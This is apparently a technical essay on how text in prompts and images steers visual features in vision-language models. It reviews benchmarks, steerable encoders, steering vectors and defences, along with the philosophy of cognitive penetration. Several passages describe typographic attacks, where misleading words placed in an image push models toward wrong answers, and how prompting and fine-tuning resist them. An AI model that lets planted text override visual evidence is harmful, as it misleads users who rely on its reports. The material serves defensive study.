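Waseda and colleagues built the RIO-Bench benchmark to test whether models use writing in an image when a question requires it and ignore it otherwise. For each scene, the benchmark includes a question about an object and one about the writing, with and without a misleading word added to the image. In the object questions, the added word is one of the wrong answer options.

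They also tried a prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) that makes the model reason about the visual content before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Object question, no added word | Object question, added word | The same with the reasoning prompt | Reading question, no added word | The same with the reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
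| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 84.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 57.6 | 72.3 | 71.1 |

The prompt helped four of the six models resist the added word but made the other two worse. It lowered reading accuracy in five. When the models had to name objects without being given options, all six did better under attack with the prompt. Prompt wording can therefore weaken typographic attacks, but not reliably. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a plain instruction to ignore the writing, because the models also write out their reasoning, and their answers can draw on it.

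The added words lowered Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's score by 36 points, more than any other model's in the table except SmolVLM-2B's. Llama keeps image features outside the text sequence, so the attack can work without image tokens in the prompt.

Fine-tuning worked far better than prompting. Training on object questions alone taught the models to resist the added words, but often made them worse at reading. LLaVA-1.5-13B's reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 84.0% to 68.5%. When trained on a mixture of object and reading questions, the two models scored 53.2% and 84.1% on reading, and both answered at least 97% of the object questions correctly despite the added words.

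To find out which part of the model had to change, Waseda and colleagues trained the encoder and the language model separately. Training only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only the encoder lowered it to 62.3%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training the language model raised accuracy from 73.7% to 97.8%, and training the encoder raised it to 83.8%. Training only the language model changed reading accuracy by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that the language model largely determines when a VLM relies on writing in an image.

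The multiple-choice format may inflate these results. Because the added word is always a wrong option, a model can learn to read it and rule that option out. Consistent with this, after mixed training Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 98.0% of the questions correctly without an added word, but 99.2% when the picture contained the most misleading kind of word. Without options, its score under attack still rose from 26.0 to 53.9, compared with 61.5 on clean images, so the training did more than teach the model to eliminate the added word. However, Waseda and colleagues report that result only for training both parts together, so it cannot confirm that training the language model alone would have been enough.

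The internal evidence on full VLMs is limited. Waseda and colleagues show attention maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B for two questions about a picture of a computer monitor. In the original model, attention in the last layer concentrates on the misleading word. After training, attention passes over the word in an earlier layer and settles on the monitor. The maps illustrate a possible mechanism, but they cover only one scene, and high attention does not prove that a token influenced the answer.

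Encoders that accept instructions offer another way to intervene. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that instructing such an encoder to ignore text made it more robust to stickers naming the wrong class. For standard VLMs, there is only behavioural evidence that a question's wording changes the effect of written words. To trace the effect, one could ask an object question and a reading question about the same attacked picture, placing the image before the question, and block the question tokens from attending to the patches that contain the word. If the object answer improved, the question tokens must have been getting the misleading word directly from those patches. If it did not, the word may already have spread to other patches in the encoder, or the answer position may have attended to the word's patches directly.

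## Methods that steer vision with text on purpose

A standard vision encoder receives no text, so if it represents some contents of a picture much more strongly than others, the question cannot correct that imbalance within the encoder. Several research groups have therefore built encoders that take text as input. Others leave the model unchanged and steer it with prompts or added vectors.

### One image vector for every question

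Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, studied this problem in CLIP, which condenses an image into a single vector. They collected photographs with human labels for objects, actions and written words. For each photograph they gave CLIP two correct labels from different tasks, such as "building" and "stand", and recorded which label's vector was closer to the image vector.

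For most photographs, one task's label was much closer than the other's, and it was hard to predict which. CLIP sometimes favoured a small piece of writing over a large object, or a minor object over an obvious action. Menon and colleagues call this task bias. They regard typographic attacks as a special case in which the attacker exploits CLIP's tendency to read.

CLIP encodes images and text separately, so rewording the labels cannot change the image vector. Prefixes that named the task had inconsistent effects. In a comparison of objects with actions, the action prefix raised the share of action answers by 29.6%, but the object prefix lowered the share of object answers by 37.5%.

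Changing the visual input worked much better. The researchers trained one extra input vector per task and placed it before the image patches. CLIP then scored the intended task's label higher than the other label for at least 99% of new photographs, compared with about half without the extra vector. However, both labels were true of every photograph, so a vector that moved every image towards action words in general would pass this test without representing any particular action more clearly.

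### Text inside a frozen encoder

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, feed a written prompt into the vision encoder. Their system, SteerViT, usually builds on a frozen DINOv2, a vision transformer trained only on images. A frozen text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a small trainable network converts them to the length of the patch vectors. New cross-attention layers in every second block let the patches attend to the prompt. In Flamingo, by contrast, text tokens attend to image features.

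If Z(ℓ) stands for the patch vectors at layer ℓ and C(ℓ) for what they collect from the prompt, the new layer computes

Z(ℓ + 1) = Z(ℓ) + tanh(a(ℓ)) × C(ℓ).

The number a(ℓ) acts as a gate that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the untrained system behaves exactly like DINOv2. If training raises a(ℓ) to 0.5, the layer adds about 46% of C(ℓ). Users can later scale all the gates down to weaken the prompt's influence.

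Ruthardt and colleagues trained only the new parts, about 21 million parameters, on 2.28 million pairs of images and descriptions. The task was to mark the patches that show the described object. The training minimizes

L = −Σ y(i) log p(i),

where y(i) is the fraction of patch i that the object covers and p(i) is the system's prediction for that patch. Marking the whole object worked better than pointing to its centre, which lowered accuracy on a later classification test from 87.7% to 80.4%.

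### Finding the fruit bowl

The researchers built a retrieval benchmark called CORE to test how far a prompt can steer the image vector. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene and used an image editor to make five versions of each photograph, each with a different added object. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the system must find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 images, of which 99 qualify, so a random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The encoder processes every image with the same prompt, such as "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples".

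The table also gives scores for prompts that describe one of the other four objects while the target stays the same. Each score is an average over the six scenes.

| Model | Where the text enters | Right prompt (%) | Wrong prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Nowhere | 43.7 | – |
| CLIP | Added to the finished image vector | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| FLAIR | A pooling step after the encoder | 81.3 | 51.9 |
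| Qwen3-VL-2B | Language model | 64.9 | 41.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | Language model | 76.0 | 52.3 |
| SAM3 | A fusion module after the encoder | 93.3 | 28.3 |
| SteerViT | Inside the vision encoder | 96.0 | 47.7 |

The wrong-prompt column matters as much as the high score because it shows how much a model retains about objects the prompt didn't name. SAM3, a model that outlines described objects, falls to 28.3% in that column. A vector that recorded only whether the prompted object was present would score about 25%, because it could rule out only the one-fifth of images that contain that object. SAM3's vector therefore retains little about other objects. SteerViT still scores slightly above plain DINOv2, so steering it towards one object does not seem to erase information about the rest of the scene.

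CORE shows only whether SteerViT represents an object's presence. The PODS benchmark is more demanding because it tests whether the model can tell one particular mug from another. DINOv2 scored 29.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. SteerViT scored 27.9 when the prompt gave only the category, 44.0 with the object's name and 58.1 with a detailed description. A vague prompt can thus make the vector slightly less useful than no prompt. The gain from a detailed prompt is harder to interpret, because a description such as "white enamel mug with black dots" also supplies the information that separates one mug from another.

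### Does the place of fusion matter?

Ruthardt and colleagues argue that text has to enter the image encoder, and that adding it afterwards does not make the image vector steerable. For CLIP, they tested this by adding the prompt's vector to the finished image vector. This is a weak comparison because every image gets the same prompt, so the addition leaves the differences between image vectors unchanged and can hardly affect which images match.

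The SteerViT experiments include a fairer comparison, a version with trained cross-attention placed after DINOv2's last layer. This version scored 93.3% on CORE, close to SteerViT's 96.0%, and did better on fine-grained classification (91.8% against 87.7%), but it did much worse on PODS (36.6 against 58.1). With DINOv2, early fusion therefore helps mainly when the prompt contains fine detail. With MAE, whose features are weaker, early fusion also helped a lot on CORE (74.9% against 41.0%).

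The comparison with language models is also less direct than it appears in the table. Ruthardt and colleagues asked those models to summarize the image in one word and took the last token's vector from the last layer. The models use that vector mainly to choose a word, so a low score does not show that the image tokens lack information about the object. The language models were also small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and did not receive SteerViT's special training. The researchers describe these models' sensitivity to the prompt as mild, but this fits only InternVL3-1B, which lost 7.6 points with a wrong prompt. Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3-2B each lost about 24.

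### What steering does to general quality

An encoder could score well on CORE by replacing the picture's content with the prompt's, so Ruthardt and colleagues tested whether SteerViT's vectors still work for ordinary vision tasks. When linear probes classified dog breeds, kinds of bird and car models, their average accuracy was 89.0% with DINOv2 and 87.7% with SteerViT. Removing SteerViT's gates lowered it to 83.5%. On a segmentation test, SteerViT scored 55.4, compared with 53.7 for DINOv2. With the gates scaled to 60% of their trained strength, SteerViT's average quality over both kinds of test slightly exceeded DINOv2's, and its vectors remained highly steerable.

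These tests used helpful prompts. The classification prompts were "the dog", "the bird" or "the car", and the segmentation prompts named the object to be found. The results show that a suitable prompt does little harm to performance. The CORE results with wrong prompts are better evidence of what happens when a prompt directs the encoder to the wrong part of the picture.

### Question-aware encoders in full models

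SteerViT outputs vectors, so its results do not show whether a VLM would answer questions better with such an encoder. Earlier designs put the question into a module between the encoder and the language model. *BLIP-2* (2023) calls this module the Q-Former, in which a small set of trained query vectors collects information from the image features. When the researchers fine-tuned it for visual question answering, they also gave it the question so the queries could focus on relevant regions.

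*InstructBLIP* (2023) extends this to many kinds of instructions. The instruction interacts with the queries through self-attention, and the queries then extract features from a frozen image encoder. The instruction therefore changes which features the queries extract, but not the encoder's patch vectors. The paper reports substantial gains on familiar and new datasets. However, the language model receives only the queries' 32 output vectors, so it cannot recover any image information they leave out.

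*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIE, an image encoder that adds the question's vectors to the patches in every layer and lets the patches attend to them. The researchers trained the encoder and its projection layer and kept the language model frozen. Their baseline was the same VLM with a standard encoder, trained further on the same data for the same number of steps.

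TIE raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 60.5 to 62.0 with a 1-billion-parameter language model and from 64.3 to 65.5 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model gained most on scanned documents, from 68.6 to 73.9, but did not gain on questions about writing in photographs. The next table shows how the smaller model's average changed with the text given to the encoder. The language model received the real question in every case.

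| Text given to the encoder in training | Text given to the encoder in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 60.5 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction and question | 62.0 |
| Instruction and question | Request to summarize the image | 61.5 |
| Instruction only | Instruction only | 60.5 |
| Meaningless text of the same length | Meaningless text | 60.3 |

The last row rules out extra computation as the cause of the gain. More surprisingly, the third row shows that about two thirds of the gain remained when the encoder did not receive the question. Training with questions evidently improved the encoder's representations of documents in general, and only about a third of the gain came from adapting to the current question.

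The benefit is also smaller when the model has more image tokens. Thirukovalluru and colleagues divided larger images into tiles, each adding 256 tokens, and the gain was 1.8 points with up to two tiles but 0.9 with up to eight. The question helps determine which details the encoder preserves, and this matters less when there is room for more of them. TIE with four tiles scored higher than the baseline with eight (68.8 against 67.9) and was slightly faster.

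With one tile, TIE needed about 18% more memory and took slightly longer to answer. The overhead is larger when a user asks several questions about one image, because TIE has to encode the image again for each question unless it is given a generic request instead.

Other designs keep an unsteered copy of the features. *iGVLM* (2026) combines a frozen encoder with a second branch that the instruction modulates, so the language model receives both general and question-specific features. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) prompts a frozen image generator with the question and combines its features with CLIP's. Both designs reduce the risk that a poorly worded question removes visual information needed for the answer.

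### Shape or texture

Prompts can also steer a VLM without any change to its architecture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an elephant with the surface of a bottle. They measured

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

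People asked to name the object choose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, an older image classifier, does so 22% of the time, and a CLIP encoder common in VLMs does so about 60% of the time. Most of the VLMs that answer the multiple-choice questions choose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time.

The researchers then asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture", and used a language model to search for more effective prompts. InternVL-Chat 1.1 scored 68% with a neutral prompt. The best prompts lowered the score to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little change in how often the model named either object. Steering towards texture was therefore much easier than steering towards shape. The search used the test images, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how well they work on new images.

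Changing the image had a stronger effect than changing the prompt. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, shuffling small squares of the image lowered shape bias to 8.4%, and adding noise raised it to 89.5%, though both changes reduced accuracy. People also resist instructions, and when told to ignore shape, they still chose it about 70% of the time.

Gavrikov and colleagues measured outputs, not internal features. They compared each VLM's answers with those of its encoder alone and examined the probabilities of the answer options. LLaVA-NeXT-7B usually gave almost all the probability to one option, and they infer from this that the language model disregards the other cue. A confident answer does not establish this, since a model can encode information that never affects its output. A switch from "elephant" to "bottle" also does not show that the model's representation of the image changed, because the language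 model could answer a prompt about texture by selectively using information from unchanged image tokens.

### Steering vectors from text-only models

Song and colleagues built their steering vectors from a VLM's own image tokens, but Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took them from the text-only language model on which a VLM was built. They wrote sentences that each contain a word for a concept, such as a spatial relation or a number. Their most successful method, mean shift, computes

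v = (average activation at the concept words) − (average activation at the other words in the same sentences).

They then added a multiple of v to the VLM's activations at one middle layer. They steered the text tokens, the image tokens or both, but never the output token. For each setting, they chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 training questions and tested on 150 others. They compared steering with the unsteered model and with the best of 30 prompts written by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent for mean shift.

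| Model and task | Unsteered | Best prompt | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial | 76.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
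| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

With 150 questions, each one is worth 0.67 points. The largest spatial gain is 11 questions, while the counting gains are between zero and four questions and could easily be chance. (The paper's abstract credits mean shift with a gain of 3.3 points on counting, but its results table gives that figure to another method, based on sparse autoencoders.)

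Most of the spatial gain came from steering the text tokens. Idefics3 uses a causal mask, so changing text tokens that come after the image cannot alter the image tokens. Its improvement from 73.3% to 80.0% must come from how the model reads the image or works out the answer. This doesn't follow for PaliGemma2, because its image tokens can attend to the prompt and could pick up the change in later layers.

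In a separate demonstration, Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange square and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens alone at layer 20. As they increased the vector's strength, the most probable answer changed to "orange" and then to "red". They interpret this as a change in perception, but the vector could also have made colour words near "red" more likely as answers. Asking the model whether the square matches a second, unsteered square would test perception without requiring a colour word.

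The main comparisons do not include random vectors of the same length, so they cannot show that the direction itself produced the gains. The vectors were also not very specific to their tasks, since in PaliGemma2-3B the vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations. A later paper on vectors for step-by-step reasoning, *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), reports smaller gains from text-derived vectors. Average scores rose from 66.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 for InternVL2.5.

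Gan and colleagues also applied their vectors to five other datasets without choosing a new layer or strength. Mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Much of that average comes from CLEVR, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. On Super-CLEVR, which is harder, it rose only from 66.5% to 68.5%. Without steering, the model did worse on the easier dataset, which suggests that something other than poor vision limited its accuracy on CLEVR. It might have misinterpreted the questions or answered in the wrong form. Comparing its wrong answers before and after steering would help identify the cause.

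## Should text be able to steer visual features?

Steerable encoders are designed to let text change visual features, and placing a question before the image also changes them in many ordinary models. Developers can't decide whether to allow this from benchmark scores alone, because features that adapt to a useful question can also adapt to a false claim. The dispute is about this kind of recoding. It is less controversial for text to guide which features the model reads, since a model could hardly answer a question it ignored while reading the image.

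### The argument for preserving it

The argument has three premises:

1. An image holds more than any one answer can use.
2. The question indicates which part matters.
3. Emphasising that part in the image tokens helps the model answer.

Even if the first premise is true, the image tokens may not need to change. The prompts that Abhinandan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B contained 2,305 image tokens on average, compared with about 65 for the system prompt and question together. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model, whereas text tokens acquire meaning gradually. The model could therefore leave the image tokens unchanged and select from them later. Defenders of steering can reply that space is scarcer inside the encoder. Gemma 3 condenses an image to 256 vectors, and no later layer can recover what the encoder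 has dropped. That is a reason to steer the encoder, but it gives little reason to recode image tokens inside the language model, because the loss has already happened by then.

The second premise is doubtful because a question can be a poor guide to what the user needs to know. Someone who asks whether the kettle is on would also want to hear about the tea towel on the next burner. A defender of recoding can reply that selective reading relies on the same question, so a poor question harms both. But the effect of recoding lasts longer. If the question about the kettle came before the image, the model has to answer a follow-up about the towel using image tokens that the first question has already altered.

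Experiments give the third premise modest support. Placing the question first lowers accuracy in most open models. Veikherman and colleagues also found that when models answered wrongly, the image tokens usually still contained the right attribute, so those models may not need a stronger representation of it. One objection is that prompt order changes more than the image tokens, including how familiar the format is. When both the image and the question appeared twice, letting the question affect the second image helped slightly, though emphasis may not be the only reason.

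### The argument for removing it

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Visual evidence should be able to contradict the text.
2. Image tokens that the text has changed are no longer independent evidence.
3. Whoever controls the text then controls the visual evidence too.

Text is sometimes more reliable than the picture. For example, a user may know that a photograph was taken under red light, or a doctor's notes may explain a blurred X-ray. The first premise allows for such cases, because it requires only that the picture can count as evidence against the text.

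A calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model has to decide whether a picture shows four flowers or three. If the text and the visual reading are independent given the true number,

odds of four after both = odds before × strength of the text × strength of the visual reading,

where the strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is with four flowers than with three. With invented numbers, let the odds start at 1 to 1, let a user's mention of four have strength 2, and let a visual reading of four normally have strength 9. The combined odds are 18 to 1. Now suppose that mentioning four makes the visual reading "four" whatever the picture shows. That reading is then equally probable with three flowers, so its strength is 1 and the odds should be 2 to 1. A model that still multiplies by 9 counts the user's claim twice.

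The second premise is too broad, because changing a visual feature doesn't always destroy evidence. For example, one number in the image tokens might be 3 for three flowers and 4 for four. If the prompt adds 1 to both, the two pictures still differ, and a later layer with access to the prompt can subtract the 1. If the prompt instead sets both numbers to 4, the evidence is lost, and no later layer can tell the pictures apart. Adding 1 can still cause errors, because the later layers may not correct for it.

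One objection to the third premise is that text can control the answer without changing how the model encodes the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, disabling a few attention heads restored the true count in most answers, so the false number in the prompt had not erased the visual evidence. Preventing text from changing the encoding would not rule out such errors, but it would preserve visual evidence to check the answer against. A developer could probe the unaltered image tokens or ask again without the false number. If the text had also altered the tokens, the probe might repeat the error.

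### Cognitive penetration

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar debate about people. Cognitive penetration occurs when someone's beliefs, desires or moods change how things look to them, beyond any effect on where they direct their attention. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, asks whether an experience altered by a belief can still justify that belief.

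In Siegel's main example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes that as confirmation. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle, in which Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he tells it back to her. The example is a problem for dogmatism, the view that if something looks a certain way and you have no reason for doubt, you are justified in believing it is that way. Dogmatism implies that Jill's belief becomes justified once she looks at Jack.

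The problem remains when the original belief is reasonable. In another example, Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she has good reason to believe he is angry, but he would now look angry to her whatever his expression. Siegel suggests that looking at him gives her no further support for that belief. This corresponds to the visual reading with strength 1 in the flower calculation.

James Pryor, whom Siegel quotes, defends dogmatism by treating the cause of an experience and what it justifies as independent issues. A defender could also compare penetration to a random "zap" that makes someone see a red cube, since that person might reasonably believe that a cube is there. Siegel answers that vanity and dogmatic belief are not like zaps, because people are often responsible for them. In *Cognitive penetrability*, Moretti concludes that objections of this kind create no substantive difficulty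 for phenomenal conservatism, a closely related view.

Siegel doesn't reject all cognitive penetration either. Training may let a radiologist see a tumour where a novice sees only grey patches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception* gives a similar case, in which a pebble looks like gold to an expert. Siegel (2018) argues that because many influences on experience do no such damage, we need a principle to separate rational influences from irrational ones. One candidate is whether an influence makes experience depend more closely on the scene, as training does when the radiologist looks at an X-ray, whereas Jill's belief makes her experience depend less on Jack's face.

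Selection can lead to a wrong judgment even when it doesn't distort what is seen. Tucker, in *Dogmatism and the Epistemology of Covert Selection*, describes someone whose desire for dessert makes them look at a pastry shop. The desire seems innocent because it determines only where the information comes from, but Siegel (2013), in *Can Selection Effects on Experience Influence its Rational Role?*, argues that selection can produce a form of confirmation bias. For example, someone who notices only the angry faces in a crowd may see each face correctly and still misjudge the crowd. A model that only reads selectively can make the same mistake.

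Some psychologists doubt that cognitive penetration happens. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects and argue that none of the evidence is compelling. They offer six alternative explanations, including memory, biased reports and shifts of attention.

Firestone and Scholl tested whether memory could explain an earlier finding about moral words. When words were flashed for 40 to 60 milliseconds, people identified moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than others. The original researchers took this as evidence that moral words are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about clothing. The words in each set were related, so reading one probably made the others easier to retrieve from memory. A similar doubt applies to logit-lens readings that repeat a word from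 the question.

Firestone and Scholl treat simple shifts of attention as changes to the input of vision, much like turning off the lights. Beck and Clevenger reply in *The folly of boxology* that attention does more than this. When people search film clips for humans or vehicles, responses in their visual cortex shift towards the category they are looking for. Attention can even strengthen responses to line orientations absent from the display, if this helps distinguish the target from similar lines. Block accepts in *Tweaking the concepts of perception and cognition* that attention to a feature directly affects perception, but thinks this is compatible with a boundary between perception and cognition. Lupyan (2017) rejects Firestone and Scholl's thesis outright in *Not even wrong*.

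### Where the comparison with models fails

The comparison may still hold even if models lack conscious experience. Siegel notes that the same problem arises when we describe perception only as taking in information from a stimulus.

A more important difference is that the text in a prompt is not the model's belief. The question "How many red shapes are there?" contains no claim, and a false claim about waterlilies is the user's. If that claim alters the image tokens and the model then repeats it, the user may take the answer as independent confirmation. Two parties are involved, as in the gossip circle, and the main worry is whether the user is justified in believing the answer.

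The psychological debate also assumes that we can separate perception from cognition. A standard VLM has one clear boundary, at the encoder's output, but it is unclear whether recoding in the language model should count as a change in perception. Developers can check whether the image tokens still distinguish three flowers from four without settling that question.

Developers can also test this directly by running the same picture with and without a sentence and comparing every activation, whereas Jill cannot look at Jack again without her belief.

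### Four effects in three cases

"Steering" covers effects with very different consequences:

- **Selecting** determines which objects or properties the model uses. A mark that identifies the relevant object belongs here, because it adds nothing about how the object looks.
- **Amplifying** strengthens content that is present in the picture.
- **Adding** introduces content that is absent from the picture.
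- **Losing** weakens content that the question did not ask about, until the model can no longer use it.

One change can have several of these effects. A prompt about shape, for instance, may amplify shape and cause the loss of colour.

If a user asks "How many red shapes?", marking the red shapes and strengthening their colour should both help the model answer. But the word "red" could also push every shape's tokens in the direction of red. Suppose a shape counts as red if its projection onto that direction exceeds 3, and that a red heart scores 4 and an orange star 2.5. Adding 1 to every score strengthens the heart's existing red to 5, but it also adds enough red to the star to raise it to 3.5, so the model counts two red shapes instead of one.

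The experiments by Song and colleagues do not rule out that text can add content missing from the image, because their amplification prompts never named an absent colour or shape. Some of their control prompts did, so projecting the image tokens from those runs onto the falsely named colours would test this possibility.

If the prompt is "Describe the four waterlilies" and the image shows only three, the model should select the flowers, may amplify their details, and should report that there are three. A painter might want it to invent a fourth, but the model can do that in its answer without changing the image tokens. It needs the correct count to add the right number of flowers. The ablation results suggest that such additions happen mainly as the model forms its answer.

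Adding content to the features is not always harmful. The absent orientations that Beck and Clevenger mention, for example, help people tell similar lines apart. Added content can do harm when later processing treats it as if it had been in the picture.

Suppose a blind user photographs a shopfront and asks an assistant, "Is this the pharmacy?" The sign reads "Perfumery", and a note on the door says the shop has moved. If the user's expectation changed how the model represented the sign, the model might misread it as "Pharmacy". If the model concentrated on the sign, it might leave out the note.

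A sighted user could notice either mistake at a glance, but this user depends on the assistant for the answer and for any warning that the question was too narrow. Losing content that nobody asked about hardly matters when the task is to count coloured shapes, but here it could send someone to the wrong address. The assistant should read out the sign and mention the note.

### Whose text may steer?

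In a model with a causal mask, a system prompt before the image and words in the picture can alter the image tokens, but a question after the image cannot. Whether text can alter the image tokens therefore has little to do with whether its source should be trusted.

The company that writes the system prompt may have information that should affect how the model interprets every image, such as "These pictures come from a thermal camera, and bright areas are hot." But a retailer could also write "Our products never arrive damaged" in the system prompt before a customer uploads a photograph of a broken cup. The customer would probably not know that the sentence was there. The company should be able to set the assistant's task, but not to override what a photograph shows.

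Users know best what they want to know, so their questions should guide which visual features the model selects. But they can be wrong about the picture, so any factual claims in their questions should remain open to correction.

Words in an image may come from someone outside the conversation. The model should report them as part of the scene, so it can still read a shop sign, but it should not treat them as instructions or as proof of what an object is. If a cup has a misleading note on it, the model should describe it as "a cup with 'teapot' written on a note".

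The effect of a piece of text is a more useful criterion than how trusted its source is, because a trusted user can miscount flowers and an unknown signwriter can give the right address. System prompts and users may both direct selection, and amplifying relevant content is acceptable if the rest remains available. No source should be able to make the model represent something as visible when it is not. The causal mask cannot enforce this distinction, because it either lets a piece of text affect the image tokens or blocks all its effects, good and bad.

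### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image before question | Changes to the image tokens by the current question | Override; effects of the system prompt and of words in the picture | Helpful marks and amplification |
| Disabling prompt-copying heads | Much of the copying of false claims | Effects of words in the picture | Some use of true claims |
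| Suppressing heads only on certain inputs | Errors on inputs that the trigger detects | Errors that the trigger misses | True claims or genuine signs that set it off |
| Second pass without the question | Nothing directly, but it can reveal errors caused by the prompt | Errors that both passes share | Extra computation and details that a neutral prompt misses |

**Image-first order** takes the least effort of these options and usually improves accuracy. It is harder to apply in software agents, which often receive their task before the first screenshot. Abhinandan and colleagues recommend repeating the task after the image, but the first copy still affects the image tokens. To remove all influence from text, developers would also have to put the image before the system prompt. That lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on both NaturalBench (from 35.0% to 33.9%) and Winoground.

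Head ablation can affect a model's answers to truthful prompts as well as false ones. Rudman and colleagues also gave their models prompts with the correct number, written as a digit. After ablation, the probability that LLaVA-OneVision-7B would give that number as a word fell by 18%. In Qwen2-VL-7B it fell by 32.6%, while the probability of the digit rose by 13.6%. These changes are partly in the answer's format and need not produce errors. Suppressing the heads that process written words would be a poor choice for the shop sign, because the user needs those words.

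**Input-dependent suppression** tries to avoid these drawbacks by acting only when it detects a likely problem, but false alarms could still outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts contain a false claim, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 prompts that contain a false claim and about 50 that don't.

Timing is also a problem, because the probe that Hua and colleagues trained to detect conflicts between image and caption approached perfect accuracy only in the last layers, while many prompt-copying heads are in the first layer. A system that relied on such a probe would have to run the model once to determine which heads to disable, then run it again with those heads disabled.

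Fine-tuning removes the need for a separate detector. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer answers grounded in the image. The trained models made fewer errors caused by the prompt and performed as well or better on other tests of hallucination and visual ability. But a model trained this way could become too ready to reject correct information from a user, so developers should test it with true claims as well as false ones.

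**A second pass without the original question** resembles a precaution Siegel describes, in which the statistician analysing an experiment does not know which hypothesis it was meant to test. The new prompt should leave out the doubtful claim but keep the topic. "How many waterlilies are there?" is a better check than "Describe the image", because a general description may not mention the number.

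When asked directly, the three models that Rudman and colleagues studied gave the correct count for only 77% to 80% of the CountBench images. A system that always trusted this count over the user's would contradict a correct user about one time in five. It would do better to check the image again when the two counts disagree, or to tell the user about the disagreement.

If the image comes first, the check takes little computation, because the system can reuse the stored keys and values of the image tokens. In the prompts that Abhinandan and colleagues measured, repeating the question added about 27 tokens, or 1%. If the question comes first, the model has to process the image again, and the two passes take about twice the attention computation of one.

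Image echoing puts two copies of the image in a single prompt, and the question can change the features of only one of them. This takes more compute than two separate passes, and the model can still answer without using the unchanged copy.

For the blind user, the second prompt could be "Read all the text in this photograph." The assistant might then find both "Perfumery" and the note on the door. The second prompt offers little protection if someone has stuck a false sign on the shop, because both passes start from the same pixels.
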